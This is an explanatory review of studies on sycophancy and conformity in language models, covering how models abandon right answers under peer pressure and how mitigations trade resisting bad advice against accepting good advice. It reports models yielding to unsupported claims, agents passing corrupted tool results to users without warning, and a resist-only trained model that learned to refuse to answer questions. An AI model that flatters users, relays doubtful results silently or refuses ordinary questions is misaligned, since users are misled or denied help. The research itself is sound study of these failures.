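*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports this test on 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2026. Each model first answered a question alone, without being allowed to reason first. It then saw four scripted "assistants" agree on a wrong answer if it had been right, or on the right answer if it had been wrong.

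The questions came from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GPQA (very hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). Without a fix, peers who gave wrong answers persuaded the models on 22.8% of the MMLU questions the models had initially got right, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA.

Hussain and Nielbo tried six methods, the first four from earlier papers:

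- Devil's advocate: one of the four peers disagrees with the rest and gives another wrong answer.
- Question distillation: the prompt tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers.
- Empowered persona: the prompt calls the model a confident, independent expert.
- Reflection: the prompt asks the model to reconsider the question on its own merits.
- Anchored reconsideration: the prompt tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason.
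- Reasoning first: the model works through the question step by step before it answers.

The first row of the table gives the average rates without a fix, and the others give changes in percentage points.

| Method | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 70.0% | 17.8% | 94.3% |
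| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

None of the first five methods passes the test on any of the three datasets. Reflection gave the largest gain in resistance on MMLU, 7.9 points, but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. Hussain and Nielbo plotted the two rates against each other and found that these five methods and the untreated models fell close to a straight line, which they call the resistance–receptivity frontier. The line also sloped downward within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two datasets. This is stronger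 evidence than the fit itself, because six points can fall close to a line by chance.

Converting the average MMLU rates to d′ and c also shows that the five methods mostly changed the models' readiness to switch. With no fix, d′ is 0.91 and c is 0.21. With the methods, d′ stays between 0.80 and 0.94, while c rises to as much as 0.54.

Reflection could still raise accuracy. The models get about three quarters of MMLU questions right alone, so they have three times as many right answers to protect as errors to correct. If a model is as likely to meet wrong peers when it is right as to meet right peers when it is wrong, the 7.9-point gain in keeping right answers outweighs the 15.3-point loss in correcting wrong ones. Reflection lowers accuracy once helpful peers are more than about one and a half times as likely as harmful ones.

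The wording of the methods explains some of the results. Hussain and Nielbo designed anchored reconsideration to raise both rates, but the peers in their experiment never gave reasons, so a model that followed the prompt could switch only if it found a reason itself. The evidence-gated instruction that Basta and colleagues tested had the same problem. The devil's advocate barely helped because its answer was also wrong. In a separate condition, a dissenter that gave the correct answer cut conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%.

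"Reflection" was a single added sentence, and the model had to answer immediately after it, so the result is weak evidence about models that have room to reflect. Qu and colleagues gave models a separate reflection step, which also prevented both beneficial and harmful revisions.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning first was the only method that raised both rates on any dataset, but neither gain was statistically significant over all MMLU subjects. Hussain and Nielbo then split the subjects into 20 where a model can usually derive the answer from the question and general principles, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, and 37 where the model mostly has to recall the answer, such as history and nutrition.

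| Subjects | Method | Resistance | Receptivity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | None | 70.7% | 62.9% | 0.9 |
| Derivable | Reasoning first | 77.9% | 72.5% | 1.4 |
| Recall | None | 76.3% | 57.9% | 0.9 |
| Recall | Reasoning first | 77.1% | 56.7% | 0.9 |

On the derivable subjects, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the recall subjects, it changed neither rate significantly. For reasoning to help both rates, the models also have to be able to complete the derivation. Many GPQA questions can be answered by derivation, but these models got only 36.9% of them right alone, and reasoning lowered receptivity on GPQA by 10 points.

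Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into two groups after seeing the pattern across datasets, which can make a chance result look like a rule. To check the division, they had a rater who knew only the written criterion sort the 57 subjects, and the rater agreed with them on 56. They also split the subjects in half and found the difference between the two groups in each half. The gain in receptivity is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

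A bigger problem is that Hussain and Nielbo didn't test reasoning without peers as a control. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so a model that later works through a maths problem will probably correct some errors whether or not it has peers. Some of the 9.6 points may therefore come from models solving the question themselves, which improves the answer but has little to do with taking advice.

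### Why right and wrong peers look alike

Hussain and Nielbo explain the frontier by pointing out that a peer who only asserts that the answer is B uses the same words whether B is right or wrong. An instruction to trust peers less therefore applies equally to correct and incorrect peers. To become more selective, the model needs a check that doesn't depend on the peers, such as its own derivation.

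The argument can be put more exactly. Suppose a model switches to the peers' answer whenever

ln(P(peers' answer) / P(own answer)) + w > 0

Here the two probabilities are the model's own before it hears from its peers, and w is the weight it gives to what they say. An instruction that changes only w moves the point at which the model switches, just as a change in c does, so any gain in resistance comes with a loss of receptivity. A derivation changes the probabilities, and a sound one changes them in opposite directions depending on whether the peers are right or wrong.

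But the formula also shows a gap in the argument. The peers use the same words each time but recommend different answers, and the model may find some of those answers more plausible than others. Suppose it is 50% sure of its own answer on two questions. It had given the peers' answer a 40% chance on the first question and a 2% chance on the second. If the peers' assertions multiply the odds by 5, the odds of their answer against the model's own rise to 4 to 1 on the first question but only 1 to 5 on the second. The model should switch on the first and keep its own answer on the second, even though the only new information in each case is the same four assertions.

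A model that follows its peers without considering how plausible their answer is could therefore learn to be more selective without an outside check. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to accept good persuasion and resist bad, and the model seemed to learn this kind of selectivity. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one were enough to predict 96% of its decisions to hold or switch. Once they accounted for plausibility, whether the proposed answer was correct made no significant difference. This selectivity is limited by the model's own knowledge, so the model will still accept wrong answers that it finds plausible.

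Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking an answer up or running a tool would lift models above the frontier, even on questions whose answers they can't derive, but they did not test this. Tools can also return wrong results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested agents with corrupted results from web searches, code and other models, and reports that they often adopted the wrong results, even over answers they got right without tools. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning and then passed it on to the user without a warning. Prompts to verify the results reduced this, and the agents kept most of their accuracy when the tools were right. That comes close to passing the strict test, probably because an agent that verifies a result can gather its own evidence.

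### Training for one goal or for both

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues were early to show that training only for resistance can backfire. They staged debates between two models over trivia questions and scored each reply by how many right answers it led to. They trained three models, released in 2023 and 2024, to prefer the better reply. One version learned only from cases where it should resist, and another learned from equal numbers of cases where it should resist and cases where it should accept.

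| Model | Training | Bad persuasion resisted | Good persuasion accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
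| Llama-3.1-70B | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training for both goals raised the acceptance and resistance rates of both Llama models, though acceptance rose only one point in the 8-billion-parameter model. Mistral's acceptance fell 6 points and its resistance rose 28, so it fails the strict test, but its judgment still improved.

A test with only bad persuasion would have favored the wrong version of the largest model. The version trained only to resist persuasion adopted misinformation in 15.1% of cases on average, against 22.7% for the version trained both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion, and 60.8% for the untrained model. But the resist-only version accepted just 13.7% of good persuasion, and in some runs it had learned to refuse to answer questions at all. The balanced test favors the balanced training, because the same procedure produced the conversations for both.

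Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, checked for the same kind of damage. Their method, SMART, searches for different lines of reasoning and rewards the steps that make the model more certain of the correct answer. To test for over-correction, they took 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong and had a hesitant user suggest the correct answer. The table compares SMART with other methods on two of their three models. The accuracy columns show how often a model answered correctly when the user's question contained an error.

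| Method | Mistral-7B, accuracy | Mistral-7B, corrections accepted | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | not reported | 11.5% | not reported |
| Step-by-step prompt | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Rewarding final answers only | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

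The anti-sycophancy fine-tuning used synthetic examples that teach a model to disagree with false claims. The three models trained this way accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. With the step-by-step prompt, models accepted most valid corrections but also most false claims.

SMART did better than every other method on both measures in these two models. LLaMA2-7B accepted slightly more corrections with the step-by-step prompt (75.2%) than with SMART (72.1%). Beigi and colleagues didn't report how many corrections the untrained models accepted, so their results don't show how much the fine-tuning reduced receptivity, or whether SMART raised it. All three models date from 2023 and 2024.

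### When good advice comes with evidence

In those debates, both sides could argue. The model's task is easier in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, because the good advice comes with evidence and the bad advice is a challenge that names a wrong answer without supporting it. A model could tell them apart from the text alone, so the identical-peers argument doesn't apply.

The researchers trained four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025) to prefer one reply over another. They used examples of holding firm under pressure, examples of updating on evidence, or both. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. A fall in yielding and a rise in updating are both improvements.

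| Model and questions | Training examples | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating when the user states the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fact-checking | Hold firm | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fact-checking | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, obscure facts | Hold firm | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra | Update | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
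| Qwen3-8B, common misconceptions | Both | +17.5 | +6.9 | +13.2 |

Training Llama only to hold firm did far more harm than good on the fact-checking questions, and adding examples of updating nearly removed the damage. On questions about obscure facts, the same training improved everything, even without those examples.

Training on both kinds of example improved all three measures in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In the other seven, at least one measure improved and at least one got worse. Three of those seven involved Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training and had less to gain. Hold-firm training made Qwen3 yield more on all four datasets, the opposite of what was intended.

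The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to copy the preferred replies, and it produced trade-offs about as often. The losses of about 50 points are real, but the researchers' count overstates how often trade-offs occur because it includes very small losses. For example, hold-firm training made Llama-3.2-3B yield 28.2 points less on obscure facts and update 5.0 points more on reference notes, but this counts as a trade-off because updating on the user's own statement fell by 1.2 points. On the 120-question misconceptions test, a change of that size can be a single answer.

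### Do the two kinds of revision share a mechanism?

To look for a cause inside the models, the same researchers identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding under pressure and the 50 that contributed most to updating on evidence. Between 38% and 90% of the neurons in the two groups were the same, depending on the model and dataset. Random selection would give an overlap of less than 0.03%. They also calculated the average change in internal activity that each kind of message caused. The two changes pointed in similar directions, scoring between 0.40 and 0.84 on a measure where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

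If yielding and updating rely on much of the same internal processing, a fix that suppresses one will tend to suppress the other. But the researchers measured both changes against a run in which the model received no second message, so some of the overlap may reflect the effect of receiving any message. A neutral message would have been a better baseline. Lee had a related problem with a similarity of 0.785 between two such directions. It looked impressive, but shuffled labels gave values from 0.6 to 0.9, so Lee withdrew the measurement.

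Lee then ran a more reliable test, training a simple classifier on questions that a model had first got wrong to recognize the internal activity that comes before a correction. Lee used the same classifier to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The classifier improved on predictions from confidence alone in all three models tested when a tight length limit cut many replies short, but it added nothing when the models could finish their replies. Harmful and beneficial revisions therefore seem to share a cause mainly when the model has no room to reason.

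Steering acts more directly on such a cause by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to make some behaviour more or less likely. In Qwen3-4B, which had to answer at once, Lee's steering cut harmful revisions from 6.1% to zero but also cut beneficial ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a pattern meant to reduce sycophancy that also reduced agreement with correct statements. That agreement fell by 30% under neutral wording, where the model had hardly been sycophantic, and by 3% under casual wording, where it had been sycophantic 93% of the time.

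Removing the shared part of the two patterns helps a little, raising the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36 in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. The researchers tried it only on the small set of misconception questions, so some of those successes could be due to chance.

### Filtering revisions afterwards

A developer could also let the model revise freely and then block the harmful revisions. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that blocking them is as hard as knowing whether the first answer was right. A revision is harmful exactly when it abandons a right answer, so any filter that recognises harmful revisions must also recognise right first answers. The available signals limit how accurately it can do this.

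Hu measured how often those signals scored a right first answer higher than a wrong one when one of each was chosen at random. Guessing would give 50%. The best signals, such as the model's stated confidence or the probability it gave to its answer, scored between 64% and 89% across six families of open-weight models, mostly from 2024. A classifier given the reasons Qwen2.5-7B stated for its revisions scored 46%, no better than guessing.

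Hu's proposition is true by definition, as Hu acknowledges, but it limits filters less than it seems to. Hu counts every revision of a wrong answer as beneficial, even when the new answer is also wrong. This is harmless when there are only two options, because the new answer must be right, but with four it may not be, so a filter should also consider the new answer.

Suppose a model is 30% sure of its first answer on each of two questions and revises both. The new answer has a 60% chance of being right on the first question but only 10% on the second. A filter that uses only the first answer's chance of being right has to treat both revisions the same way. A filter that compares that chance with the new answer's allows the first revision and blocks the second, which gives the best chance of a right answer on both questions. How much accuracy a filter can save therefore doesn't depend only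 on what the model knows about its first answer.

Hu's measured limit is also not a strict ceiling, because it comes from all questions, while a filter applies only to those on which the model changed its answer. The scores on these two sets of questions are guaranteed to match only if right and wrong first answers that look equally strong are equally likely to change. Hu compared the scores in eight combinations of model and dataset. In seven, harmful revisions were no easier to recognise than right answers in general. In the eighth, Gemma-2-9B scored 86% on revisions and 72% overall, but it made only 35 revisions, so the difference could be due to chance.

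An imperfect filter can still help. If the scores for harmful and beneficial revisions follow bell curves with equal spreads, a filter that scores 86% can block 78% of harmful revisions and only 22% of beneficial ones. At 57%, the lowest score on revisions in Hu's tests, it would block 55% of harmful revisions and 45% of beneficial ones, barely better than blocking at random. The better filter fails the strict test because it lowers receptivity, but it would still raise accuracy unless beneficial revisions were more than about three and a half times as common as harmful ones.

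Hu also steered models along the direction that separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Moderate steering changed harmful and beneficial revisions by nearly the same amount. Strong steering of Qwen2.5-3B cut harmful revisions by 63 points and beneficial ones by 30. Hu rejects this as a usable fix because it prevents too many beneficial revisions. If both kinds of advice were equally common, though, the steered model would end up with more right answers. Llama-3.1-8B showed no comparable effect, so the result may not hold for other models.

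Filtering is harder when models revise one another's answers over several rounds. In Hu's experiments, groups that started mostly wrong usually agreed on a wrong answer. Hu's simulations suggest that a filter scoring 89% would still leave 41% of the worst-placed groups stuck on a wrong answer, and that a filter would need to score about 96% to prevent nearly all such failures.

Lee tested a related idea on individual models by steering them to hold firm only when a classifier judged the first answer to be right. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones 81% of the time, but the steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. A perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9 points. In practice, Hu's pessimism about filters is more accurate than the bell curves suggest.

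### How general the trade-off is

The trade-off appears most reliably when an instruction changes only how much a model trusts others, and the model must answer immediately with only unsupported assertions to go on. Hussain and Nielbo found it in nearly every model they tested under those conditions. Steering usually produces it too.

A model can get better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Training on examples of both improved both rates in two of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' three models, and in more than half of the combinations in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Reasoning also improved both rates on questions that models could work out. In Lee's tests, longer replies let models correct many more errors with little or no increase in harmful revisions. In each case, the model either got more evidence about the question, from its own reasoning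 or from the adviser, or learned to make better use of what it already knew.

A model's starting point also matters. One that gives in to almost everyone has a lot of poor judgment to correct, and the clearest joint gains came from Llama models that had yielded easily. Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure fairly well, was much harder to improve. This is a reason for caution about extending the results to current leading models, since none of the studies above tried these training methods on them. Basta and colleagues found that two GPT-6 models discriminated far better than smaller open-weight ones, so a better balance is clearly possible, but their tests can't show which part of the models' training produced it.
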